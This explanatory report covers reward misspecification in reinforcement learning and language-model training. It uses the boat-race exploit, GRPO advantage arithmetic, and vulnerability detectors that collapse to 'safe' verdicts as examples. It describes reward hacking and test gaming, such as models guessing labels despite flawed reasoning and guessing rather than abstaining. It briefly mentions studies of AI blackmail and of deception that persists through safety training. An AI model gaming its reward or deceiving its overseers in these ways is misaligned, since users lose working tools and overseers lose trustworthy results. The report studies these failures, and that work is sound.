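# Reward misspecification in reinforcement learning: how agents exploit a simple success reward

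## What is reward misspecification?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, a scoring rule turns the result into a number called the reward, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Reward misspecification occurs when the scoring rule gives a high reward to behaviour the designer does not want. For example, suppose a program is rewarded for answering questions correctly, and the same answer is usually right. The program can collect most of the reward by always giving that answer, whatever the question. Researchers have documented stranger cases in simulated robots, video games and, more recently, language models that write and run code.

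### Agents, policies and rewards

The agent is the program that learns. Its environment consists of the tasks, the observations it receives, the actions it can take and the scoring. A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that the agent uses to choose an action in each situation. Many policies assign each action a probability, so the choice is partly random. An episode is one run from start to finish.

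*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates the terms with a thermostat that must keep a room at 70°F. The situation is the current temperature, say 65°F, and the two actions are turning the heater on and turning it off. The reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At first, the policy switches the heater on and off at random, and the temperature swings wildly. Over many episodes, the agent learns that heating a cold room brings more reward, and it settles on a rule such as turning the heater on below 70°F and off otherwise.

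What training tries to maximise is the expected return. Add up the rewards in an episode, then average over all the episodes the policy could produce, weighting each by its probability. For a policy π and episodes of T steps,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step t, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1. Take γ = 1 and an episode of 100 temperature readings. A policy that keeps the room in range for 30 readings on average has an expected return of 30; one that manages 90 has an expected return of 90. Neither the heating bill nor the wear on the heater enters the sum, so a policy that switches the heater every few seconds loses nothing by it.

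For language models, an episode is often a single step, where the prompt is the situation and the model's whole response is the action. Many such models are trained on a success reward, which is 1 if the final answer or outcome is marked correct and 0 otherwise. The expected return is then the probability of being marked correct.

### How training uses the reward

Policy-gradient methods, the usual choice for language models, repeat a short cycle. First the current policy produces a batch of actions. The procedure then scores each action and subtracts a baseline, such as the average reward, which leaves the action's advantage: how much better or worse than usual it turned out. Finally the procedure shifts the network's parameters θ in the direction

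$$\Delta\theta \propto A\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

The gradient on the right is the change in the parameters that makes action a more likely in situation s, and A is the advantage. The update raises the action's probability when A is positive and lowers it when A is negative, and the size of A scales the update. The advantage doesn't depend on how the agent arrived at the action, so a lucky guess and a careful derivation that earn the same reward against the same baseline have the same advantage.

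*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the variant that now dominates, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) calls it the "workhorse" of training on verifiable rewards, meaning rewards that a checker can compute from the output. GRPO samples a group of G outputs for the same prompt (64 in *DeepSeekMath*) and compares them with one another. The group-normalised advantage of output i is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

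$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose 2 of 8 outputs earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each successful output has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all eight earn the same reward, each reward equals the mean, so the group contributes nothing to the reward-driven part of the update.

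Researchers disagree about whether to divide by the standard deviation. The division magnifies the advantages on prompts where nearly all outputs have the same reward. A lone success among 64 outputs gets about +7.9, and a lone failure gets about −7.9. Lambert recounts that Liu and colleagues proposed dropping the division in 2025 for this reason, although this weakens the signal from hard prompts that only a few attempts solve. The division also magnifies the advantage of an output that exploits the checker. If 63 outputs fail and one incorrect output passes, the incorrect output gets the +7.9.

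GRPO also limits how far a single update can move the policy, and its original form adds a penalty for drifting from a reference model, typically the model before this training. *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* notes that many implementations set the penalty to zero. Without it, only the reward drives changes to the policy.

### Proxy rewards, true rewards and verifiers

The true reward measures what the designer wants. It is often unavailable during training, because it costs too much to collect or nobody has managed to write it down. The agent therefore trains on a substitute, called a proxy reward. For the thermostat, the true reward might be comfort at a reasonable cost, and the proxy is the number of readings near 70°F.

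In language-model training, the proxy usually comes from a verifier, the program or model that determines whether an output counts as correct. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the typical form, in which the reward is 1 if the output is equivalent to the reference answer and 0 otherwise. For code, the verifier can run the generated code. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes how DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero using only rules of this sort, which checked the accuracy and format of its responses.

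A bug-free verifier can still be a proxy. A matching final answer does not guarantee sound reasoning, and a program that passes its tests may fail on untested inputs. *DeepSeekMath* notes that training algorithms treat the reward signal as fully reliable, although nobody can ensure that it always is. For example, it reports that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a collection of mathematical solutions, were wrong even though well-trained annotators had labelled them carefully.

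### The boat race

The standard illustration of a misspecified reward comes from *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), an OpenAI blog post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei. It describes CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people take the goal to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but players score by hitting targets along the route, and progress around the course earns nothing directly. OpenAI had included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games, assuming the score would reflect the goal of finishing.

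The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets again and again, timing its movement to arrive just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track. On average, it still scored 20 per cent higher than human players, and higher than it could have by completing the course normally.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues) puts the true reward of circling in the lagoon at 0, since the boat makes no progress along the track and loses the race. The paper also explains why this is worse than a noisy reward. Random scoring errors tend to cancel out over many episodes, but the score for circling is too high every time, so more experience only strengthens the agent's preference for it.

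OpenAI's post shows that a capable learner and an ordinary-looking score are enough to produce such an outcome. It cannot show how common these outcomes are, because it is an anecdote about one game, with no count of runs and no comparison of training methods. *Specification gaming*, an essay from the AI company DeepMind (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), describes the targets as a shaping reward, which is a reward for intermediate steps meant to make the final goal easier to learn. In this case, the shaping reward changed which policy was best. The essay adds that a better algorithm can make the result worse, because a poorer one might never find the intricate solution and so stay closer to what the designer intended.

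### Gaming, hacking, tampering and misgeneralisation

The boat's behaviour is specification gaming, which Krakovna and colleagues define as satisfying the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. The definition also covers people and systems that do not use reinforcement learning. Krakovna and colleagues give the everyday example of a student who copies homework to get the right answers. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) mentions a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection, that was supposed to produce a circuit that keeps time. It produced a radio that picked up the regular emissions of a nearby computer.

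The boat's behaviour is also reward hacking, because the literal objective was a reward and the agent increased it at the expense of the true objective.

The boat earned its score without tampering with the reward channel. The score counter worked as the game's makers intended, and every hit was real. Tampering would have meant changing the counter, for instance by overwriting the memory where the game stores the score. Amodei and colleagues point out that something physical, such as a sensor or a set of transistors, has to compute even the most abstract reward, and that an agent with enough reach could in principle interfere with it. Researchers often call this wireheading. The two problems need different fixes. Rewarding the boat for progress along the course would have removed the incentive to stay in the lagoon, but it would not have protected a counter that the agent could overwrite.

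Some cases fall in between. Everitt and colleagues imagine a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. They treat the boat, the shower and deliberate hijacking as one mathematical problem, in which a corruption function turns the true reward in each state into the reward the agent observes. This is reasonable for studying learning, since in all three cases the agent observes a high reward in some state and can't tell from that reward alone whether it matches the true one.

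Goal misgeneralisation differs from reward misspecification because it can occur even when the reward is correct. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gave the first empirical demonstrations of agents that keep their skills in new situations but use them to pursue the wrong goal. A clear example comes from Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know at the start. It earned a positive reward for each correct sphere and a negative one for each mistake. During training, an expert bot visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always visited them in a wrong order. The agent kept following, competently avoiding obstacles but accumulating negative rewards, even though it could observe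 them.

This failure differs from the boat race because the reward was correct: the agent among the spheres received a negative score as it failed, while the boat in the lagoon earned a high score for behavior its designers didn't want. The remedy also differs. In another experiment, Shah and colleagues changed the training situations without changing the reward. Their agent collected apples for reward and could pick up shields against monsters. After training on episodes of 25 steps, in which monsters were nearly always present, it kept gathering shields once the monsters had gone. An agent trained on episodes of 100 steps behaved almost identically to one trained on the full 200.

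The border is less clear than this suggests, because Krakovna and colleagues count the choice of training environment as part of the task specification. In their view, episodes that are too short would also be a specification error.

### Where the terms come from

The idea behind reward misspecification predates the term. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people use it as a target. Amodei and colleagues apply this to a cleaning robot. The amount of bleach a robot uses may ordinarily track how much it cleans, but a robot rewarded for using bleach can pour it down the drain.

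Everitt and colleagues trace the term "reward hacking" to a 2005 book by Marcus Hutter, where it referred to wireheading. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* widened it to any "easy" solution that formally maximises the objective but perverts the designer's intent, and listed several sources, including Goodhart's law and interference with the reward mechanism. DeepMind's 2020 essay made "specification gaming" the general term and drew on a collection of around 60 examples. Skalse and colleagues formally defined reward hacking in 2022.

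Usage has stayed loose since then. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), which applies criminological theory to AI models, reviews tampering under the heading of reward hacking. It also includes experiments on blackmail in a simulated workplace and on deception that persists through safety training, though neither behavior has to raise any reward.

From here on, this report uses stricter definitions. Reward misspecification is a gap between the proxy reward and the true reward that lets unwanted behaviour score well. Specification gaming is behaviour that exploits such a gap in any objective, and reward hacking is specification gaming by an agent whose training or evaluation uses a reward. Tampering with the reward channel is a special case of reward hacking, but goal misgeneralisation is not reward hacking. None of these terms implies that the agent intends to cheat; the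 boat's policy, for example, circled the lagoon because circling had earned more points.

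## Why can always giving the majority answer maximise a success reward?

An agent can exploit a success reward with a much simpler policy than the boat's. Suppose it examines 1,000 pieces of code and answers "yes" or "no" to whether each contains a security vulnerability. The correct answer is "yes" for 100 of them, so the base rate is 10%. The agent earns 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one.

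The majority policy answers "no" every time. It is right about the 900 safe pieces and wrong about the 100 vulnerable ones, so it earns 0.90 per case. Suppose an informed policy reads the code first and answers "yes" for 70% of the vulnerable pieces (its hit rate) and 10% of the safe ones (its false-alarm rate). It is then right about 70 vulnerable pieces and 810 safe ones, 880 in total, so it earns 0.88 per case. Switching from the informed policy to the majority policy raises the reward by 0.02 per case but cuts the number of vulnerabilities found from 70 to zero.

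### When the informed policy wins

Write b for the base rate, h for the hit rate and f for the false-alarm rate. The average rewards are

$$R_{\text{informed}} = bh + (1-b)(1-f), \qquad R_{\text{majority}} = 1-b$$

and the difference between them is

$$R_{\text{informed}} - R_{\text{majority}} = bh - (1-b)f$$

The informed policy gains bh from its hits and loses (1 − b)f through its false alarms. It comes out ahead when

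$$\frac{h}{f} > \frac{1-b}{b}$$

The right-hand side is the odds against "yes". In the example, the hit rate is 7 times the false-alarm rate, but the odds against "yes" are 9 to 1, so the informed policy earns less reward than always answering "no". Solving for b shows that it earns more only at base rates above f/(h + f), which is 0.1/0.8, or 12.5%. At that rate, 1,000 cases would produce on average 87.5 hits and 87.5 false alarms, which would cancel out.

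| Base rate | Always "no" | Informed policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.990 | 0.898 |
| 10% | 0.900 | 0.880 |
| 12.5% | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| 20% | 0.800 | 0.860 |
| 50% | 0.500 | 0.800 |

The condition is harder to meet when one answer is rare. At a base rate of 1%, a policy with a 70% hit rate has to keep its false-alarm rate below about 0.7% to earn more than always answering "no". At a base rate of 5%, even a policy that caught every vulnerability would earn only 0.905 if it raised false alarms on 10% of the safe code, against 0.95 for always answering "no". Above 50%, the majority answer becomes "yes", and by the same reasoning the informed policy in the example loses again once the base rate passes 75%.

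Subtracting a point for each wrong answer does not help. Li, Yu and Wang (2026), in *From SFT to RL*, tested several rewards for training language models to detect vulnerabilities. The simplest gives +1 for a correct label and −1 for a wrong one. Under it, the majority policy averages 0.80 per case and the informed policy 0.76. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, explains why the order stays the same: multiplying every reward by a positive constant, or adding a constant to all of them, leaves the optimal decisions unchanged. In GRPO the updates don't change either, because the group-normalised advantage cancels both the scaling and the shift.

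### The best response to an alarm

The informed policy raises 160 alarms, 70 of them real and 90 false, so the chance that the code is vulnerable after an alarm is 70/160, or about 44%. Answering "yes" to all 160 would earn 70 points, and answering "no" would earn 90. In the 840 cases without an alarm, only 30 pieces are vulnerable, so "no" is the better answer there too. An agent whose only information is the alarm therefore maximises its reward by always answering "no".

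Following only some of the alarms does not help either. An agent that follows each alarm with probability q earns an average reward of 0.90 − 0.02q, which is highest when q is zero.

The alarm is informative, since it raises the chance of a vulnerability from 10% to 44%. But under a success reward, that information helps only if it changes which answer is more likely. Elkan notes more generally that classifiers built to maximise accuracy implicitly use a probability threshold of 0.5. Evidence that still leaves the probability of "yes" below one half doesn't change the best answer.

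The objective is therefore at fault. As in the boat race, a weaker optimiser could serve the designer better, because one that got stuck at 0.88 would leave a usable detector. Other learning methods have the same problem. Elkan reports that when every answer but one is rare, C4.5, a program that builds decision trees, often prunes its tree to a single node that gives the common answer. He calls the result "useless for decision-making" if missing a rare case has serious consequences.

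*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Imbalanced Classification* (2019) describes a related bias that arises during training. It splits the loss of a reward-predicting network into a part from the common class and a part from the rare one. When both classes have equal rewards, the common class contributes more because it has more examples, and this biases the network towards it. The calculation above concerns the optimum rather than the learning process, so it would hold even for an agent that learned from both classes equally well.

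The result depends on how well the agent can separate vulnerable pieces from safe ones. Suppose that 50 of the 160 alarms were strong, and 40 of those were real. An agent that answered "yes" only to strong alarms would be right about 40 vulnerable pieces and 890 safe ones, earning 0.93, more than the majority policy. It would still miss 60 of the 100 vulnerabilities, including 30 that had set off weak alarms.

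### Why balanced data is not enough

One remedy is to train on equal numbers of "yes" and "no" cases. In the example, if only the label is rewarded, the informed policy then earns 0.80, while always giving the same answer earns 0.50. This advantage shrinks, and can vanish, if one answer is harder to get fully right than the other.

Suppose a "yes" earns the reward only if the agent also names the type of vulnerability, while a "no" needs no further detail. Let p be the chance that the code is vulnerable, given what the agent has observed, and c the chance that it names the right type when the code is vulnerable. Answering "yes" then earns pc on average and answering "no" earns 1 − p. "Yes" is the better answer only if

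$$pc > 1-p, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad p > \frac{1}{1+c}$$

If the agent always names the right type, c is 1 and the threshold is 0.5. If it names the right type a quarter of the time, c is 0.25 and the threshold rises to 0.8. An agent that is 75% sure the code is vulnerable would then earn more on average by answering "no" (0.25) than "yes" (about 0.19).

In a balanced set of 1,000 cases, the informed policy raises 350 true alarms and 50 false ones. An alarm therefore means an 87.5% chance of a vulnerability, so answering "yes" still earns slightly more on average than answering "no". The policy names the right type in a quarter of its true alarms and correctly clears 450 safe pieces, for an average reward of about 0.54 against 0.50 for always answering "no". Its lead is less than 0.04, down from 0.30 under the label-only reward. A weaker policy, with a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm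 rate of 20%, would average 0.70 under the label-only reward but 0.475 under the stricter one, less than for always answering "no".

The same requirement makes unbalanced data a bigger problem. With c = 0.25, the average reward from each hit falls to a quarter of its former value. The condition for the informed policy becomes hc/f > (1 − b)/b, and the base rate at which it breaks even rises from 12.5% to about 36%.

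Vulnerability detection uses rewards of this kind. Li and colleagues trained on pairs of code samples, one vulnerable and one patched, which keeps the two answers balanced. One of their stricter rewards requires the model to predict a weakness type that closely matches the recorded one in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue. *VULPO* (2025), which also trains models to detect vulnerabilities, reports that these models often spot a vulnerability correctly but give it an inaccurate CWE label, so c is below 1. The value of 0.25 used here is only an illustration.

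How far the threshold moves depends on how safe code is scored. When Li and colleagues evaluate models by weakness type, they count a patched sample as correctly handled even if the model reports some other weakness in it, because their data only record whether the target vulnerability is present. Many false alarms are therefore not penalised, so the threshold of 1/(1 + c) would be too high. A policy that always reported some far-fetched weakness would also get the same score as one that always answered "no", since both would be right about every patched sample and wrong about every vulnerable one.

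A stricter reward may still be the better choice. Li and colleagues found that rewarding the label alone led to reward hacking, since a model could earn the reward by guessing correctly despite flawed reasoning. They report substantial gains from rewards that check whether the model has identified the root cause. They also warn that a model can guess a common type, such as a buffer overflow, without understanding the code. If a quarter of the vulnerabilities were buffer overflows, always naming that type would be enough to reach c = 0.25. A model can therefore still rely on the majority answer when the designer requires extra detail to make guessing harder.

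### Guessing instead of abstaining

The same comparison of expected payoffs explains why a success reward encourages guessing. If an agent could answer "I don't know", it would earn 0, the same as for a wrong answer, so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected reward.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that abstaining is never optimal under binary grading, where a correct answer scores 1 and everything else, including an abstention, scores 0. Whatever the test-taker believes about the answer, at least one possible response has a positive chance of being correct. They argue that this helps explain why language models keep producing hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined used binary grading. The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit for "I don't know",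 though possibly less than for a fair answer containing false statements.

A penalty for errors changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs L points and an abstention scores 0, an answer with probability p of being right earns p − (1 − p)L on average. It is worth giving only if

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

Penalties of 1, 3 and 9 therefore correspond to confidence thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%. (The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

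In the original example, a penalty of 3 and the option to abstain make the alarm useful again. After an alarm, "no" is still the more likely answer, but its probability is only 56%, so the agent should abstain on those 160 cases. It should answer "no" to the other 840, where it is right 810 times and wrong 30 times. That earns 0.72 per case, compared with 0.60 for answering "no" to everything. The agent still never answers "yes", but the cases where it abstains now include 70 of the 100 vulnerabilities.

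In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of the work published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. The model o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly, and abstained on 2.6%. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and abstained on 63.2%. Although o4-mini made more than three times as many errors, it scores higher on accuracy alone. A penalty of about 0.08 points per error would make the scores equal, and any larger penalty would put GPT-5-mini ahead.

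The researchers also told the models that only correct answers would earn credit and that they should make their best guess. GPT-5-mini then almost stopped abstaining. Its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2% under the same instructions, and its error rate rose to 76.7%. Per 100 questions, it gave about six more correct answers and 56 more wrong ones than it had without these instructions.

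These results show that a model that guesses can score higher on accuracy than one that abstains. They don't show that binary grading caused the guessing, because the researchers compared finished models and did not train any under different rewards. The link to training is inferred from developers' incentives. Developers use benchmark scores to choose data, algorithms and models, so behaviour that raises those scores is likely to persist.

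### When accuracy is the right goal

The majority policy is fine for a designer who wants accuracy, provided that both kinds of error are equally bad, the base rate in use matches the one in training, and nobody needs the answers for any other purpose. For example, suppose a machine sorts parts into two bins, and moving a misplaced part takes a minute in either direction. The policy with the fewest errors then also wastes the least time. If that policy sends every part to the same bin, the designer should accept it or do without the machine.

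Security reviews rarely meet these conditions. A false alarm takes some of a reviewer's time, while a missed vulnerability might let an attacker into the system. The informed policy raises 90 false alarms and misses 30 vulnerabilities, whereas the majority policy misses all 100. The informed policy does less total harm if a miss is more than 9/7 (about 1.3) times as harmful as a false alarm. If a miss is ten times as harmful, and a false alarm counts as one unit of harm, the majority policy does 1,000 units of harm and the informed policy 390.

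Elkan gives the general rule. When correct answers cost nothing, the agent should answer "yes" if

$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false alarm}}}{C_{\text{false alarm}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

If a miss is penalised ten times as heavily as a false alarm, the threshold for answering "yes" is 1/11, or about 9%. The 44% chance after an alarm is above it and the 3.6% chance without one is below it, so the best policy is to follow the alarm. If a miss is penalised more than 27 times as heavily as a false alarm, the best policy is always to answer "yes". A repair that gives too much extra weight to the rare answer can therefore make the agent give that answer every time.

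In some tasks, the harm done by a mistake varies from case to case. Elkan's example is a bank deciding whether to approve a credit card transaction. Approving the transaction loses the full amount if it is fraudulent and earns 2% of the amount if it is legitimate. Refusing it gains $20 if it is fraudulent and loses $20 if it is legitimate. The bank should therefore refuse a $10 transaction when the chance of fraud is above about 40%, and a $1,000 transaction when it is above about 4%. To maximise a success reward, the bank would instead use a threshold of 50% for both. Kalai and colleagues make a similar point about language models, which do less harm by inventing the meaning of an acronym than by inventing the capacity limit of an elevator.

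The answers may also be useful in a way that accuracy does not measure. A reviewer with time to inspect 160 of the 1,000 pieces would find 70 vulnerabilities by following the alarms. Under the majority policy, the reviewer would have to choose pieces at random and would find only 16 on average, because every piece gets the same answer.

Finally, the base rate may change after training. If it rose from 10% to 30%, the majority policy's accuracy would fall to 0.70, while the informed policy would score 0.84. Elkan shows how to recalculate a probability for a new base rate, provided that the vulnerable and safe cases each keep the same characteristics. An alarm that meant a 44% chance of a vulnerability at the old rate would mean a 75% chance at the new one. But this correction needs a probability that varies with the input, and a policy that has learned only to answer "no" does not provide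 one.

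## Does training settle on a single answer in practice?

Training can fail to find a policy that earns the highest possible reward. The result depends on where the policy starts, which answers it tries and how quickly it learns to tell the cases apart. In several published runs, the policy ended up giving the same answer to almost everything, while in others with similar rewards it kept improving.

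### How the drift begins

The simplest policy to study ignores the code altogether and answers "yes" with probability t. One adjustable number, the bias θ, sets this probability through t = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). If b is the base rate, the expected success reward and its gradient are

$$J(\theta) = tb + (1-t)(1-b), \qquad \frac{dJ}{d\theta} = t(1-t)(2b-1)$$

When the base rate b is below one half, 2b − 1 is negative, so training lowers the bias whatever its current value. With b = 0.1 and t = 0.5, the gradient is −0.2.

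A neural network has far more parameters than this, but it can usually shift all its answers in one direction at once. Every training case contributes to that shift, and in the earlier example safe pieces of code outnumber vulnerable ones nine to one. The network has to find patterns that separate safe code from vulnerable code before it can use the code itself, and this may take much longer. The policy can therefore move most of the way to the majority answer before it learns anything about vulnerabilities.

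The drift slows as "yes" becomes rarer, because t(1 − t) shrinks. But recovery also gets harder, because a group with identical rewards, such as one where every answer is "no", gives GRPO no signal. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) gives the chance of such a group as p^G + (1 − p)^G, where G is the group size and p is the policy's chance of success on the prompt. For the blind policy, p is t on vulnerable code and 1 − t on safe code, so the formula gives the same result for both.

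| Chance of "yes" | Gradient at a 10% base rate | Identical groups of 8 | Identical groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.200 | 0.8% | under 0.1% |
| 10% | −0.072 | 43% | 0.1% |
| 1% | −0.0079 | 92% | 53% |
| 0.1% | −0.0008 | 99% | 94% |

Suppose that "yes" has fallen to 1% of answers by the time the network can recognise the strong alarms from the earlier example, 80% of which are real. Answering "yes" to them would now raise the reward. But strong alarms make up only 5% of cases, and only 8% of groups of eight contain a "yes", so a "yes" to a strong alarm appears in only about one group in 260.

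GRPO magnifies a lone success, so the update is large when one occurs. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) calculates an advantage of about 3.87 for a lone success in a group of 16. In a group of eight it is about 2.65, so escape is slow but possible. However, a lone false alarm in a group of eight gets −2.65, and at a 10% base rate, nine out of ten of the blind policy's rare "yes" answers are false alarms. If that policy answers "yes" 1% of the time, dividing by the standard deviation in groups of eight makes the average push towards "no" about three times as strong. The large advantages help only once the network can tell the strong alarms from the other cases.

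Groups with identical rewards are common in real training. *PAPO* (2026) found that the share of samples with zero advantage rose from about 40% to 69% during training of Qwen2.5-7B, one of Alibaba's open language models. The paper links this rise to the model's improvement. Rewards are also identical when the model gets every answer in a group right, so the rise is not evidence of a collapse.

A penalty for drifting from the reference model can keep the policy from settling almost entirely on one answer, but only if the penalty is large. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) describes the optimal policy, which gives each output a probability proportional to its reference-model probability times e^(r/β), where r is the output's reward and β is the weight of the penalty. For the blind policy, r is the average reward of each answer, 0.1 for "yes" and 0.9 for "no". If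 the reference model says "yes" half the time, a β of 1 leaves "yes" at 31%, but a β of 0.1 leaves it at about 0.03%. Li and colleagues set β to 0 in their vulnerability experiments.

On balanced data, 2b − 1 is zero, so the blind policy has no average drift. The drift returns if a "yes" must also name the right type of vulnerability to earn the reward. If the policy names the right type with probability c, the gradient becomes t(1 − t)[bc − (1 − b)]. With b = 0.5, c = 0.25 and t = 0.5, that is −0.094, almost half the size of the gradient at a 10% base rate.

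### Detectors that call code safe

Two research groups have reported a shift towards "safe" verdicts after training vulnerability detectors with rewards that depend on the weakness type. In *VulnLLM-R*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2025) first trained a 7-billion-parameter model to imitate the reasoning of two larger teacher models, then tried to improve it with GRPO and a related method, DAPO. Their reward had four levels, from highest to lowest: the right verdict with the right weakness type, the right verdict alone, a wrong answer, and a badly formatted answer.

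Performance fell and the rate of missed vulnerabilities rose "dramatically", although Nie and colleagues give no figure. They left reinforcement learning to future work. Their main training set was almost balanced, with 6,585 benign samples and 6,382 vulnerable ones, but for reinforcement learning they used only cases that the teacher models had failed to solve. They do not report how many of those cases were vulnerable. If the teachers' failures were mostly false alarms, most of the cases would have been benign, and a drift towards the majority answer could explain the result.

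Nie and colleagues instead hypothesise that the model learned to answer "benign" because that was easier than naming the right type. The reward they describe only partly supports this. On vulnerable code, answering "vulnerable" with the wrong type still scored higher than "benign", so it would have had the higher advantage in any group that contained both answers. The type requirement could weaken the incentive to answer "vulnerable" on those cases, but it could not reverse it. The incentive to answer "benign" must have come from somewhere else, most obviously from the benign cases, where every answer of "vulnerable" was wrong. A second run on the same cases, without the type requirement, would have helped to separate the two explanations.

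Li and colleagues provide a clearer case, because their paired data were balanced. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on worked examples and then applied GRPO with several different rewards. Under the reward for naming the weakness type, performance dropped sharply and the model came to call nearly all code safe. They attribute this to naming the type being much harder than answering "safe", which fits the higher threshold for "yes" derived earlier. They graph the decline but do not give the final share of "safe" answers.

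A reward for the label alone did less damage, but still left the model worse than before reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues measure this with Pairwise Pass@1, or P-Pass@1. The model answers eight times for each pair of code samples, one vulnerable and one patched. P-Pass@1 is the percentage of attempts in which the model identifies the target vulnerability in the vulnerable version and does not report it in the patched one, so a model that always gives the same answer scores zero.

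| Training of Qwen3-4B | P-Pass@1 | Target found in vulnerable code | Target reported in patched code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 7.45% | 8.6% | 4.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 14.95% | 17.3% | 5.4% |
| GRPO, label reward | 11.52% | 12.9% | 3.0% |
| GRPO, root-cause-based reward | 21.08% | 26.0% | 10.0% |

The last two columns follow from the paper's breakdown of the pairs. The model trained on labels found fewer vulnerabilities and raised fewer false alarms than the fine-tuned model, as expected from a shift towards "safe", but it did not always give the same answer. The model trained with the root-cause-based reward shifted the other way, reporting more vulnerabilities in both versions.

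The misses in these figures include answers that reported the wrong vulnerability, not only answers that called the code safe, because a judge model checked whether each answer identified the root cause. The row for the label reward uses MARCO, another research group's method, which may differ in more than its reward. In a separate comparison of rewards, however, Li and colleagues again found that the label reward left the model below its starting point. In one passage they credit the 21.08% to a reward with a detailed rubric for each sample, but elsewhere they name a simpler root-cause reward as their default. All the training runs used one 4-billion-parameter model and code in C or C++.

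In the same experiments, Li and colleagues found that the model's final P-Pass@1 was 9.1% lower in relative terms when it had five rounds of supervised fine-tuning before GRPO instead of three. They attribute the drop to reduced exploration, with the model so settled on certain responses that it rarely sampled better ones. Removing pairs that the fine-tuned model had got right in all eight attempts or in none also lowered the final P-Pass@1, from 18.77% to 16.02%. Pairs that give no signal at the start may therefore become useful once the policy has changed.

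A medical classifier gives more direct evidence about class balance. In *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (2026), Zhou, Chen and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to predict patient readmission from hospital discharge summaries. They report that without class balancing, reinforcement learning over-predicted the more common outcome and collapsed, while batches with equal classes kept training stable. Their balanced method, which also skips cases whose sampled answers all earn the same reward, raised macro-F1, which weights both outcomes equally, from 0.620 to 0.652. A constant answer cannot score above 0.5 on this measure, so the balanced model was still using the summaries.

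### Forecasts of 50%

A policy can also settle on a constant that no success reward would favour. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, trained language models to estimate the probability of real events. In one set of experiments, the models could look up old versions of Wikipedia articles, and the reward depended on whether each event had happened. The models consistently settled on forecasting 50% for every question. Their Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 or 0), was 0.25, where lower is better.

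This differs from the majority policy because Levy's rewards were proper scoring rules, which give the best expected score to a forecaster that states its true belief. A forecaster with useful information should therefore beat any constant forecast. Among constant forecasts, 50% is the best only if exactly half the events happen. If 40% happened, always forecasting 40% would score 0.24. The failure therefore came from the learning, since the reward did not make 50% optimal.

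Levy blames noise. If an event has a one-in-six chance, a forecast of 17% is right, but when the event happens, a forecast of 90% gets a higher reward. To test this, Levy trained a small model on school maths problems with answers between 25 and 75. In the noisy version, a problem whose answer was 40 had a 40% chance of being labelled 100 and a 60% chance of being labelled 0. After 512 examples, the model trained on these noisy labels gave the original answer about 65% of the time, with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points between runs. A model trained on the exact answers reached 75%, and one rewarded only for correct formatting reached 67.5%.

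The noise clearly slowed learning. Levy also concludes that it was usually harmful in itself, but this is less certain because the noisy runs averaged only one standard deviation below the format-only result. Replacing outcomes with prices from Polymarket, a prediction market, worked better. Levy scored the forecasts by their negative cross-entropy relative to the market price, where values closer to zero are better. The 1.5-billion-parameter model improved from −1.66 to −0.42, while the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored −0.62 without this training.

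In a note added to a later version of the thesis, Levy says the outcome-based results are weaker than they first seemed. The experiments used GRPO's division by the standard deviation, and later work showed that removing this step improves calibration, the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies.

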